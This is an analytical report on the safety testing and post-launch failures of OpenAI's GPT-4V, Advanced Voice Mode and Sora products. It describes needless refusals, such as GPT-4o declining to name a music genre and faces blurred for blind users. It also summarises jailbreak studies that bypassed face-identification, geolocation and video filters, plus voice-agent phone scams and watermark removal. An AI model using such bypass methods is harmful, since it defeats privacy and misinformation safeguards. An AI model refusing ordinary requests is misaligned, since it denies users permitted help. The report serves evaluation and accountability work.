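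As with GPT-4's text safeguards, whether GPT-4V refused depended on how hard the user tried to get around the safeguards. Safety training taught it to refuse to identify people but left its ability to recognise faces intact. When an attack got past the refusal, GPT-4V usually gave the right name.

OpenAI had tested a different kind of jailbreak, turning a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to check whether attacks that failed as text would succeed as images. In a related test on screenshots of forbidden requests, the model and its added filters met OpenAI's target of 100 percent refusals. The system card reports no test in which someone tried to get around the model's refusal to identify people.

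A later study shows that a safeguard can stop nearly every attack and still be easy to defeat. In *Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 1,200 candidate attacks on the face safeguard. Only 54 worked at the first attempt, and only three of those produced the right name more than 70 percent of the time. An evaluator who tried each candidate once would have reported an attack success rate of 4.5 percent, even though an attacker could get the right name most of the time by reusing the best three.

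### Grading the failure

This was a missed failure. OpenAI had tested identification and reported that it could "effectively steer" the model to refuse. It could arguably be called a known failure, because the company also described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and had already disclosed that GPT-4 could be jailbroken. But anyone who read the figures of 98 percent and 0 percent would have expected an occasional leak, not an attack that produced a name for almost every photograph.

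Its severity is 1 because the researchers demonstrated the fault on celebrities and harmed nobody. The model couldn't recognise most of OpenAI's own staff, so it would have been little help to a stalker trying to identify a stranger. This inability probably protected private individuals better than the model's refusals did. The protection may have had gaps, though. David Redmond, who used Be My AI during the trial, wrote that it had once given him somebody's name without his asking, but he did not say whether the person was well known.

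The delay helped. OpenAI held back a version that could identify public figures and later released one that refused every direct question in the outside test. Those refusals stop casual attempts to identify people, which are probably most attempts, but they did not stop a determined attacker. More months of the same trials might not have changed that, because few of the testers were attacking the face safeguard. The students' timetable suggests that a few weeks of deliberate attacks would have exposed the fault before launch.

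The face identification problem was harder to fix. In their 2024 study, Wu and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-4V and found that a simple attack got it to give a name for American celebrities about 4 percent of the time. Attacks already selected for their success worked 76 percent of the time on average, and the best one worked 95.3 percent of the time. For Chinese celebrities the average was only 32 percent, which again suggests that the people the model was least able to recognize were the safest.

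### Finding where a photograph was taken

GPT-4V could also work out where some photographs were taken, and OpenAI acknowledged that this might expose people who did not want to be found. It said that "in most cases" the model went no further than naming the city. For photographs of people, OpenAI listed three kinds of request that the model would refuse: those asking for a person's identity, sensitive traits such as race, or unfounded conclusions about the person. The list did not include location, so location privacy depended largely on the model's limited ability to pinpoint places.

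Later models are better at identifying locations, which shows how quickly reassurances like OpenAI's about GPT-4V can become outdated. But these models are different products, so their results cannot show that OpenAI's statement was wrong in 2023, and this report does not count the location claim as a failure of the GPT-4V launch.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked 13 models for the address. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the radius used in California's privacy law. With one guess per photograph, GPT-5 was precise 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 20 percent. A group of 268 people without special training was precise 6 percent of the time. When GPT-5 gave an answer, its median error was 4.4 kilometres, compared with 37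 kilometres for the people.

GPT-5 placed about one photograph in six within a short walk of the right spot, which is close enough to matter to someone hiding from a former partner. OpenAI's old description would otherwise almost fit GPT-5, since an error of 4.4 kilometres usually means the right city but the wrong street.

Testing only on photographs from California may make locating pictures look easier than it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on some of the same Californian pictures and on street views from 88 countries in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. The four models located 17 to 19 percent of the Californian pictures to within a kilometre, but only 5 to 11 percent of the street views. They located 51 to 61 percent of the Californian pictures to within 25 kilometres, roughly the size of a city.

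Some newer models refuse to locate photographs, and Wang and colleagues had to use jailbreaks to get enough answers from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, their jailbreaks raised both models' answer rate to 100 percent. Without a jailbreak, more than 94 percent of the refusals still described the visual clues to the location and withheld only the final answer. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave a usable address for 13 percent of photographs, but that a reworded request got an address for 74 percent of those it had left unanswered. As with GPT-4V and faces, training taught the models to withhold an answer that they could still work out.

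### What the caution cost blind users

The face safeguard also took away information that sighted people get by looking. Jonathan Mosen, a blind executive in New Zealand, had used the early version to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom. By July 2023 the app had stopped describing people's faces to him and reported that they were obscured for privacy. He told The New York Times that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

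Mosen and other testers often wanted only a description of a person, not a name. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) distinguishes identifying a person from describing one, and says that users wanted descriptions to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. Blurring a face prevents both uses because it hides the person's expression as well as their identity.

The restriction on describing faces changed several times in September. In a post on AppleVis (2023), a website for blind users of Apple products, a man wrote that the assistant had declined to describe a beach photograph of his wife in more detail, citing her privacy, while she sat beside him laughing. The next day another user reported that the assistant could describe faces again. The following week, according to Redmond, it began to reject every image containing a face, and arguments in Facebook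 groups reached "boiling point". Be My Eyes published its explanation on 18 September, and face descriptions returned the next day.

On the four-step severity scale, this loss would rank as a 2, because it caused real people distress and inconvenience, while the jailbreak ranks as a 1. The comparison somewhat understates the safeguard's value, since any stalking it prevented can't be counted. The wait also kept the assistant from most of Be My Eyes' roughly 500,000 blind and low-vision users. Fewer than 200 of them could use it before August, and *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) reports that even at launch just over 19,000 had tested it.

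OpenAI lifted the restriction on describing faces almost everywhere but kept the ban on naming people. Lonergan reported that the founder of Be My Eyes said the company had solved the problem by blocking the feature in Illinois. Be My Eyes (2024) later credited its blind testers, saying their feedback and data had persuaded OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of faces. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI was concerned about both the law and what the model might say.

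Be My Eyes kept blurring faces in Illinois. According to its help page *Using Be My AI*, which was still online in August 2026, the company believes its descriptions are legal but fears lawsuits under the state's biometric privacy law, which have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The page describes the 2008 law as 15 years old, so the text probably dates from 2023 and is weak evidence of current practice there. Elsewhere, the company's terms of service shifted some of the legal risk to users. Anyone who submits a picture of themselves or others agrees to processing that some jurisdictions might consider biometric scanning, though the other people in the picture have not agreed to it.

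## Advanced Voice Mode: voice imitation, scams and attachment

GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, takes in and produces sound directly, so it can fail in ways a text-only model cannot, such as speaking in somebody else's voice. In June 2024, OpenAI postponed the launch by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse "certain content", according to a statement reproduced by 9to5Google (2024).

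By then, most of the outside testing was over. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers tested the model from early March to late June, first on unfinished versions and finally through the iPhone app. Together they spoke 45 languages, a clear improvement on the mostly English testing of GPT-4. OpenAI reported no further round on the app in July, so the extra month probably went more into fixes than into looking for new faults. The feature already worked during the wait. According to Willison's *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (2024), a few users got it by accident in late June, and one recorded it telling a ghost story with thunder effects.

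### Slipping into the user's voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering, without being asked. heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* describes a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and continues in the red teamer's voice. The likely cause is that GPT-4o generates speech by continuing the audio it is given. That audio includes both a sample of the approved voice and the user's speech, and the model can continue either.

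OpenAI trained the model on examples that kept to the approved voice. It also built a separate classifier, a program that compares the model's voice with the approved one while the model is speaking. If the two don't match, the system ends the conversation.

OpenAI reported that the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it caught, was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Reported precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

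Neither figure can be applied directly to everyday use. OpenAI did not say how many clips it tested, and even catching all of 300 deviations would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1 percent. Precision also depends on how common deviations are. If half the test clips were deviations, a precision of 0.96 would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the normal clips. At that rate, most alarms would be false in ordinary conversations, where deviations are rare.

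Some users reported the fault after release. One user claimed to have a recording of it in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*. Another said there that the app had spoken a sentence in their voice that they had never said. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a developer reported similar mimicry in 2025 from OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products on the model. The app's classifier may not have been running there. All of these reports are based on the users' own accounts.

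The tendency to imitate voices was a known failure, because OpenAI had disclosed it as a remaining weakness. An imitation that got past the app's classifier would be a missed failure, because OpenAI had reported catching 100 percent of meaningful deviations and called the remaining risk minimal. The severity so far is 2 at most, for users who found it unnerving. It would not be surprising if a few imitations got past the classifier, given how many people use voice. By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week spoke to ChatGPT, some only to dictate, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

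### Strange sounds and needless refusals

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 June 2025 confirm that Advanced Voice Mode still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who heard an advertisement mid-conversation, although OpenAI didn't run any at the time. In a clip described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation*, the app began answering a question about download speeds in its normal voice, which became steadily more demonic. TechRadar could not reproduce the effect.

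In the thread *Hallucination from Realtime audio API*, several developers using the API reported hearing nearly identical emotional monologues about a promotion at work or a place on an art course. One suspected that the monologues came from a test of the voice's emotional range, and another could trigger the fault by staying silent. The repeated wording makes it plausible that the model was reproducing training or test material, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

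These speeches did not appear in the transcripts. This could be a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because OpenAI's voice moderation filter works on a transcription of the audio. OpenAI had acknowledged before the wider release that transcripts could miss noises, sound effects and wrong voices. The fault has also appeared in a newer model, gpt-realtime-2. In *Bug Report*, a developer described its transcript stopping mid-sentence while the listener heard the rest.

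Before launch, OpenAI built a filter to block music, mainly for copyright reasons, but reported no test for strange sounds that nobody had requested. It knew about these sounds by the June 2025 update, which it released with a warning about them.

The safeguards also blocked harmless requests. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models handled well, often because it refused. For instance, it would not name the genre of a piece of music. OpenAI already knew from its own tests that the model sometimes refused when it should have answered. Correct refusals to identify a person by voice rose from 83 percent in an early version to 98 percent in the released one. But the released model still failed 17 percent of the time when it should have identified the speaker of a famous quotation.

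### Automated phone scams

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang of the University of Illinois tested whether GPT-4o could carry out the practical steps of a phone scam. They used the model through its programming interface and gave it control of a web browser. One of them played a gullible victim who handed over passwords and security codes. They ran five scams five times each on real websites and checked, for example, that money had moved between bank accounts.

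| Scam | Successes in five calls | Length of a successful call | Cost of a successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 (60%) | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 (40%) | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 (40%) | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 (20%) | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Posing as the US tax authority to obtain a gift card | 1 (20%) | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

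Nine of the 25 calls (36 percent) succeeded. With so few calls, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent, and the differences between the scams mean very little. Many failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, so better speech recognition would probably make such scams succeed more often.

The costs leave out failed calls. If a failed call cost as much as a successful one of the same kind, a success would cost about $1.80 on average. That is still cheap, but the experiment did not test the hardest part of a scam, which is persuading a suspicious stranger. Other researchers have begun to test this. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which an automated calling system obtained sensitive information at substantial rates.

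This was an untested failure with a severity of 1. OpenAI's red teamers had looked at fraud and impersonation, but the company reported no test in which the model talked to a victim while operating the victim's accounts. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle passwords, but a standard jailbreak got around this. The restriction to preset voices did not prevent the scams either, because they did not require a particular person's voice.

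The study provides little evidence about the month's delay. It tested the programming interface, a different product built on the same model, and OpenAI's external red teaming of that interface was still under way in August 2024, after the first users had received Advanced Voice Mode in the app.

### A jailbreak study of the older voice mode

*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that storytelling prompts raised the attack success rate from 3.3 to 77.8 percent. The researchers tested the ChatGPT app in May 2024, two months before the first users got Advanced Voice Mode, so the results don't show a failure of that feature.

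The study mistook the app's existing voice mode for the new system. Willison (2024) explained on 15 May, in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, that the app was still using a chain of three models. The first turned speech into text, GPT-4o answered in writing, and the third read the answer aloud. The study therefore measured the text version of GPT-4o, used by voice, and should not be counted against Advanced Voice Mode. If it counts against any launch, it is the launch of the text version, which reportedly had about a week of safety testing.

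The starting figure of 3.3 percent also exaggerates the rise. It comes from reading existing text jailbreaks aloud, which took 171 seconds on average, and the app sometimes began to answer during a pause. When the researchers asked their 30 forbidden questions directly, the app answered seven, or 23 percent. Storytelling therefore succeeded a little over three times as often as plain questions.

OpenAI read its existing text safety tests aloud to the released system, which gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent in writing. OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards, and said it was still developing remedies. This was therefore a known failure, but OpenAI did not report how often it happened.

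### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI also warned that people might become attached to a humanlike voice. Some early testers had used phrases such as "This is our last day together", and the company said the effects needed study over longer periods. It later took part in two studies with MIT Media Lab researchers.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

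For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on it and slightly less lonely than those who typed. The regression coefficients for emotional dependence were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. For loneliness they were −0.04 and −0.03. Dependence was low when first measured, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but that measurement came after a week of use and so missed any earlier change.

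People who used the chatbot for longer each day were more dependent on it (coefficient 0.10), lonelier (0.03) and less likely to socialise with other people (−0.05). The chatbot may not have caused this, because participants chose how long to talk and lonelier people may have talked more. The advantages of voice shrank with longer use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text.

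Comparing people at equal usage may make the voice modes look less harmful than they are. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If longer use causes harm, an engaging voice causes some of that harm by keeping people talking, and an analysis that holds time constant doesn't count it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and its heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day.

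Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied ordinary users through automated analysis of over 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey replies. In a preliminary sample, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But they were slightly more common in the older Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode, so the more lifelike voice did not obviously create more attachment. The researchers suggested that users may not yet have been used to it. Some people were certainly attached to the old voice, and OpenAI, which announced in August 2025 that it would retire Standard Voice, kept it after users objected.

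Attachment is best classed as an untested failure. Red teamers had looked for signs that people treated the model as human, but OpenAI had not measured how weeks of use affected users. The one-month delay was long enough to run a 28-day trial, but not to recruit participants and analyze the results as well. The trial's small effects would hardly have justified holding the product back, and it could not have shown what happens to the heaviest users over a year.

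### How OpenAI tests voice now

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, and made it ChatGPT's default voice. The company had also changed its safety tests. In 2024 it had relied largely on text tests read aloud by a speech program, which left out background noise and the emotion in real voices. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results on recordings from users who had agreed to share them and on synthetic speech written to target difficult cases.

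| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real recordings | GPT-Live-1, real recordings | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The comparison favours GPT-Live, because OpenAI built the tests that use real recordings around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. A new model with different weaknesses would score better on them even if it were no safer overall. Even so, on emotional reliance GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on the real recordings, though the difference was not statistically significant, and much higher on the synthetic ones. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with users who keep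 pushing. Synthetic tests alone would have suggested that the problem was mostly under control.

Voice imitation seems to have become less of a problem. OpenAI reports that when red teamers tested GPT-Live without its outer filters, the model handled voice cloning and impersonation in line with company policy by default. OpenAI gives no rate, but this suggests that the model now relies less on a classifier. Separate checks during a conversation can still steer or interrupt an answer, or end the call. On 31 July, 23 days after launch, OpenAI added an inaudible marker to GPT-Live's audio that lets anyone check whether a recording came from it. The marker could help an investigator after a scam, but it probably wouldn't help the target during the call.

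OpenAI could build the tests on real recordings only because people had already used Advanced Voice Mode. Delaying the product longer in 2024 would not have produced such recordings, but a longer release to a small group might have. OpenAI now plans to keep measuring emotional reliance after launch.

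## Sora and Sora 2: misuse of generated video

OpenAI previewed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and launched it that December, and the documented harm was small. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025 with a free app built around people's likenesses. Within two weeks, people had used it to make abusive videos of dead celebrities and fake news footage that millions watched. OpenAI has never said how long it tested Sora 2, and the two products differed in many other ways, so it is unclear whether more testing explains the smaller documented harm from the first Sora.

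### How OpenAI tested the first Sora

According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), red teamers tried a version without safeguards in early 2024. From September into December, outside red teamers in nine countries tested successive versions of the finished product and examined more than 15,000 generations. More than 300 early users, many of them artists, made over 500,000 requests in nine months.

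The red teamers found that some fictional settings weakened the filters against sexual content until OpenAI added protection, and that the editing tools could turn an acceptable video into a prohibited one in stages. OpenAI tightened its filters in response.

Classifiers screened the text and any uploaded images in each request, a language model rewrote the prompt and removed the names of public figures, and more classifiers scanned the finished video. Because a video takes a few seconds to generate, OpenAI could use that time to run a slower check with a customised GPT model.

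OpenAI also limited Sora to paying subscribers aged 18 or over and let only a small pilot group upload pictures of people (OpenAI, *Sora is here*, 2024). Every video carried C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature that records a file's origin. Videos also had a visible watermark by default, but OpenAI let paying users download copies without it after artists explained how it limited their work.

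The system card includes three sets of test results:

| Test | Test set | Share of prohibited items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and suggestive content | About 200 violating samples | 97.6% | Not reported |
| Deceptive election content | About 500 synthetic prompts | 98.2% | 11% of flagged items |
| Realistic images of children | 4,974 images, 1,589 of them realistic children | 97.9% | 19% of flagged items |

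In the nudity test, the checks on prompts and uploads caught 97.25 percent of the samples, so scanning the finished videos stopped only about one more. Most false alarms in the child-image test came from cartoons and other fictional pictures of children, which OpenAI meant to allow.

These tests measured how well the filters caught content that OpenAI had banned. Gregory (2024), who directs the human rights group WITNESS, noted in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here* that the red teaming focused less on videos that mislead because of their context. Gregory also thought that Sora was too poor at human movement to produce believable protest footage, a limitation that Sora 2 overcame within a year.

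### Why the first Sora took ten months

The US election probably influenced when OpenAI released Sora. In March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that misinformation was "certainly a consideration" and that OpenAI would not release anything it wasn't confident about when it came to elections (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* later stated as fact that OpenAI had delayed Sora until after the election for this reason.

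Sora came out five weeks after the vote, which fits that account. But OpenAI did not mention the election as a reason for the wait at launch. Kevin Weil also did not include it among the obstacles he listed in late October, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*.

The evidence for a capacity problem is stronger. Murati had said in March that Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. It needed a few minutes to make a 20-second video, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI will release Sora to the public this year*. OpenAI then built a faster version, Sora Turbo, but it attracted so much traffic at launch that the company suspended new sign-ups, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

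Cost alone would probably have ruled out a mass release in the spring. Safety work could have delayed the launch only once the faster version was ready, and OpenAI has not said when that was. If it was ready when product red teaming began in September, the safety delay was about three months, part of which may have been due to concern about the election. Safety work delayed the launch by at most the full ten months, and probably by far less.

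### The leak and the studies of bias

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora published a way for anyone to use it. They accused OpenAI of using them for publicity and controlling what they could share. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, explained that the artists had shared access to the tool, not the model itself, so OpenAI could cut off that access. It did so after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

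The leak was a security lapse in a staged release, and neither report describes anyone being harmed by the videos. The artists' complaint may matter more for judging the delay. If the programme was mainly promotional, as they said, the nine months of early access are weaker evidence of careful testing than one might infer from the number of requests. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that the artists had helped it prioritise safeguards.

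The best-documented fault after launch was stereotyping. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, gave Sora 12 short prompts ten times each. Every nurse and secretary was a woman, and every muscular person was a man. When the researchers asked for a chief executive who could be either sex, all ten videos showed men. Ten videos per prompt are too few for precise rates but enough to show a strong tendency.

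Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, generated 3,660 videos. They used an image model to turn each video into a list of numbers, so that similar videos had similar lists. They then measured how much closer a video of a person was to videos of pleasant things than to videos of unpleasant things, and compared groups of people with a standard effect size:

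d = (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) / standard deviation of all scores

Videos of white Americans scored as more pleasant than those of Black Americans (d = 1.13), and videos of women scored as more pleasant than those of men (d = 1.07). A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. The image model may have its own biases, although its scores for ten everyday categories agreed closely with human ratings.

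Sun and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to avoid bias. It shifted the videos towards women and Black people regardless of the starting point, which reduced some stereotypes and strengthened others. For instance, the videos of janitors and postal workers already resembled those of Black people, and the instruction increased the resemblance.

Bias was a known failure because OpenAI had acknowledged problems with demographic representation in the system card, though it published no measurement of them. The severity is 1 because the studies identified nobody harmed by the bias. The AI Incident Database still lists it, based on a WIRED investigation. The OECD's automated monitor classed the launch itself as a hazard and found no actual harm in the coverage (OECD, *OpenAI launches Sora video AI, raising deepfake and IP risks*).

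### How long OpenAI tested Sora 2

Sora 2 added sound and more realistic movement. Its app, which was at first invitation-only and limited to iPhones, showed ten-second clips in a feed that Platformer compared to TikTok. The app's main attraction was the "cameo", a recording of a user's face and voice that Sora could insert into any scene. Users could also let others put them in videos.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes red teaming by internal staff and outside testers, but gives no dates, number of testers or length of testing. The best evidence about the timing is Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said the app project began around 4 July 2025, 88 days before launch. His colleague Thomas Dimson called the work "a pretty crazy sprint". The team added cameos after the project began, so it must have had even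 less time to test that feature.

OpenAI may have started testing the underlying model earlier, since research on it had continued after the first Sora's launch. OpenAI could have tested the app for at most 88 days, close to the roughly three months outside red teamers spent on the first Sora as a finished product. The two releases differed more clearly in early access, as OpenAI had watched outside artists use the first Sora for nine months and describes nothing comparable for Sora 2.

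Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the launch "rushed" in a letter quoted by CyberScoop. J.B. Branch, who leads the group's AI accountability work, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI should have stress-tested the product first. Neither account includes evidence of how long OpenAI tested Sora 2. A sprint to build an app is consistent with rushed testing but does not prove it. This report counts a launch as quick only when a source documents short or absent safety testing, so Sora 2 does not qualify.

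OpenAI published test results for its filters. It collected thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming, ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and measured how well the filters sorted the resulting videos. The filters stopped 95.1 percent of unsafe videos in the violence category and 99.7 percent in the self-harm category, and the rates for sexual content, extremism and political persuasion fell in between. They allowed between 94.6 and 99.1 percent of harmless videos, depending on the category.

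A small failure rate still produces many failures at Sora 2's scale. Sahai put the number of generations at almost seven million a day. At that daily volume, users generated as many videos in about three minutes as the first Sora's red teamers had examined in their autumn campaign. If one request in a thousand were for a prohibited violent video and the filters missed 4.9 percent of those, about 340 would get through every day.

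The system card has no results for fabricated news, copyrighted characters or videos of dead people. All three caused trouble within weeks.

### Copyrighted characters and dead celebrities

OpenAI had decided to let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported on launch day. Within hours of launch, users were making videos of cartoon characters as Nazis and criminals. Marketing AI Institute reported that two days after launch, Sora appeared to be blocking new videos of such characters, but the feed was still full of old ones. OpenAI soon backtracked, but users found ways around the new controls, according to Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming*.

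More testing would probably not have prevented this, because the model was doing what OpenAI's policy allowed. Asking a few film studios about the policy before launch might have been more useful. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* reports that Altman said a week later that the launch's "number-one lesson" was, to some extent, the need for more computing power.

The videos of dead celebrities also resulted from a policy. *Dream machine* (2026) recounts that OpenAI required consent to use a living person's likeness but exempted historical figures and dead celebrities. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stuttering and drooling, and of John F. Kennedy joking about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. OpenAI removed the King videos after his relatives complained. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) noted that OpenAI restricted videos of King,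 Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers only after family estates and an actors' union protested.

Both cases are closest to known failures, although OpenAI would have called them policies. The King videos have a severity rating of 2 because they distressed real people.

Accounts differ on whether Sora 2 protected living public figures at launch. CyberScoop reported that it launched with no safeguards against impersonating celebrities, and that OpenAI changed its policy in October after objections from the actor Bryan Cranston and his union. But OpenAI stated in its system card, dated launch day, that Sora 2 blocked videos of public figures who had not consented. Both accounts make sense if the block existed but did not always work. In an outside test on 10 October, Sora refused to depict Ukraine's president by name but produced a lookalike from an indirect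 description. This was a missed failure, since OpenAI had reported the safeguard as working. Five days later the indirect description no longer worked, so OpenAI seems to have fixed that particular gap quickly.

### NewsGuard's test of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ran the test, which focused on fabricated news. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. They asked Sora for a video of each claim and, if it refused, reworded the request up to twice.

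Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 claims at the first attempt and for 16 (80 percent) after rewording. The 16 included all five claims from Russian influence operations. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott the company had never announced. The four refusals had no obvious pattern. For example, Sora did not make a video of a false claim about vaccines and cancer, but it made one of a false claim that Pakistan had transferred fighter jets to Iran.

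Because the test used only 20 claims, the true rate for claims of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. The researchers tested no other video generator and did not show the videos to ordinary viewers, so the result is better evidence of how readily Sora makes such videos than of how many people would believe them.

This kind of request was also difficult for a filter to catch. A video of an official tearing up ballots contains nothing that OpenAI prohibits in every context, and the same scene could belong in a drama. OpenAI had already acknowledged in the system card that classifiers could not easily detect some deceptive content. However, most of the 16 videos imitated news broadcasts, a format OpenAI could have restricted without checking whether each claim was true.

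NewsGuard found three Sora videos, with millions of views between them, that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. Gregory had thought the first Sora could not convincingly fake this kind of protest footage. In another case, Fox News initially reported on a series of fake clips of Americans raging about losing food benefits as if they were genuine. Some of the clips briefly showed a Sora watermark, but CyberScoop could not establish which model had made them all.

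The viral videos rate at most a 2 on the four-step severity scale. They deceived many people, but neither source identifies anyone who was injured or lost money as a result. The scale may understate this kind of harm, because it is hard to measure how a false belief about the police affects a viewer.

OpenAI's protections for teenagers also appear to have failed. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), by the campaign group Ekō, found that teen accounts could make videos of school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. OpenAI had promised tighter filters for these accounts, so this counts as a failure that testing missed. As with GPT-4, good average results (99.7 percent for self-harm) did not rule out harmful output.

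### Removing the watermark

At launch, every Sora 2 video carried a visible, moving watermark. Within about a week, half a dozen websites offered to remove it. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three, and all of them worked within seconds. NewsGuard tried one free tool, which took about four minutes and left some blurring where the mark had been.

Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable, because people had released similar tools within hours of earlier launches. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, had seen tools that also defeated the hidden metadata. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes another safeguard, an internal search tool that could trace a video back to Sora. The tool might help OpenAI's investigators, but viewers on other companies' apps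 could not use it.

The pepper-spray videos spread with their watermarks intact, and many viewers still seemed to take them for real. A better watermark would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

OpenAI later relaxed its rules. By 23 March 2026, it was promising in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) to put visible watermarks on "many outputs" instead of all of them. Users could also upload photographs of other people if they declared that those people had agreed. OpenAI said that it applied stricter filters to videos made from these photographs and that the videos would always carry watermarks when shared.

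### Why OpenAI closed Sora

A day later, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April 2026, and the API was due to follow on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI cited its need to focus and growing demand for computing power as reasons for closing the Sora app, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). It said the research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, for use in robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) added that Sora used a lot of computing power and that downloads had fallen 45 percent by January. The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

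The summary in the OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora App After Deepfake Harms and Backlash* gives a different explanation, attributing the shutdown to a backlash against deepfakes. A language model wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The monitor's evidence is mixed, since its classifier labelled four of the six articles listed with the entry as incidents and two as news about a business decision.

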